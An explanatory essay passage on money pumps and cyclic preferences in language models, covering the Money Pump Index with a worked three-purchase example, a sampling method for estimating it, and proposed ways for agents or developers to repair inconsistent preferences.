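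*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also warns that a trader could use a money pump to take wealth from the person a model acts for. Its experiments, however, consist of single choices between investments that differ in expected return and risk. The 12 models tested were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, which suggests that a pump built on a stable cycle would rarely work on such simple choices. But changing an option's position in the list could change how much a model valued it. When two options are nearly equal, a trader who controls how they are listed might therefore be able to sell the same asset back and forth.

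An experiment on how much an agent loses by trading on cyclic preferences would need a control in which the agent receives repeated offers to swap the same two options. Without this control, researchers could mistake losses from random answers or order bias for losses from cyclic preferences.

### The Money Pump Index

Economists can use records of a shopper's purchases and the prices alone to estimate how much a money pump could take from that shopper. If someone buys one basket of goods when another costs the same or less, they reveal that the first is at least as good to them. If the other basket costs less, they reveal a strict preference for the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of these preferences that contains a strict one.

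The Money Pump Index, introduced by Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum in 2011, measures how serious each violation is. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases. The table shows what each basket cost at each set of prices, with the basket the shopper bought in bold.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First prices** | **$11** | $8 | $15 |
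| **Second prices** | $7 | **$9** | $8 |
| **Third prices** | $12 | $13 | **$15** |

The shopper chose basket 1 when basket 2 was cheaper, basket 2 when basket 3 was cheaper, and basket 3 when basket 1 was cheaper. These choices form a cycle. A trader could sell the shopper each chosen basket and at the same time buy the next basket in the cycle, both at current prices. The trader would receive 11 + 9 + 15 = $35 and spend 8 + 8 + 12 = $28. After buying and selling each basket once, the trader would have a profit of $7, which is 20% of the shopper's spending.

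In general, let pᵢ be the list of prices at the i-th purchase in a cycle and xᵢ the basket bought, so that pᵢ·xᵢ is what the shopper spent. The index for the cycle is

MPI = Σ pᵢ·(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) / Σ pᵢ·xᵢ,

where the basket after the last one is the first. The example also contains two shorter cycles. Baskets 1 and 2 have an index of 5/20 = 25%, and baskets 2 and 3 have an index of 3/24 = 12.5%. The average over all three cycles is about 19%. This is not the share of the shopper's money that a trader could take in total, because the cycles overlap.

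Echenique and his co-authors recommend reporting the mean or median over all cycles, but there can be too many cycles to list. With 25 purchases, there are about 1.2 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the exact mean is NP-hard.

Kader's solution is to sample cycles. The program puts the n purchases in a random order and extracts (n − 1)² cycles, or 576 for 25 purchases. These consist of every run of two or more consecutive purchases, closed by a step back to the start, and every two-purchase cycle between purchases that aren't neighbours in that order. The program discards any cycle that doesn't violate GARP and repeats the process with new random orders.

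Short cycles appear more often than long ones, so a simple average of these cycles would be wrong. With three purchases, each cycle of two appears in all six possible orders, but each cycle of three appears in only half of them. The program weights each cycle to correct for how often cycles of its length appear. As the number of sampled orders grows, the estimate approaches the true mean. Kader applied the method to supermarket purchases by 396 households that violated GARP. The computation took seconds, and the results closely matched those from an older shortcut that counts only cycles of up to four purchases.

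Andrews proposes similar tests for language models, in which a model spends a budget on different goods as prices change. He notes that the index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but that it can jump after a tiny change in what the agent buys. In Kader's example, if basket 3 had cost $9 at the second prices, the index for baskets 2 and 3 would be about 8%. At $9.01, the index for that cycle would drop to zero, because the shopper could no longer have afforded basket 3 instead of basket 2. A training signal works best when small changes in behaviour have small effects, so the index is awkward to use as one.

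### Agents that repair their own preferences

An agent that finds a cycle in its preferences could try to remove the cycle before anyone exploits it. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests switching to the ranking that requires the fewest changes, counting each preference deleted or added as one change. The simplest method checks every possible ranking. Another deletes a minimum feedback arc set and then lists every ranking that fits the remaining preferences. The essay proves that the two methods give the same results. For preferences with strengths, the essay uses the Hodge decomposition and keeps only the ranking part.

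The main objection is that several rankings can be equally close. Three rankings tie when three options form a cycle and only the winner of each pair counts, as shown in the section on deleting comparisons. If 30 options form ten such cycles, and every option in an earlier cycle beats every option in a later one, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equally close rankings. The essay's methods return all of them, but the agent still has to act on one.

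The strengths of the preferences can break the tie, as they do in the three-option example. But if all three preferences are equally strong, the agent needs another rule. It could adopt the ranking that puts whatever it currently holds first, which would immediately stop it from paying for trades. But two copies of the agent that hold different options would then have different values.

Preferences over lotteries are harder still. The essay considers two ways to represent inconsistent preferences of this kind and finds neither satisfactory. The first can't express some common human inconsistencies. The second can, but the essay finds no algorithm for repairing them.

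Andrews suggests repairing cyclic preferences during training by adding a penalty that is zero whenever some utility function explains the model's choices. The developer doesn't have to specify the utility function, so the penalty alone doesn't favor the ranking A, B, C over B, C, A. Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model can still have terrible goals.

A developer can break the tie between equally close rankings by deciding what the agent should prefer. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. If an agent trades with someone else's money, it makes sense for that person to choose the ranking, since they will bear the cost of a bad choice.
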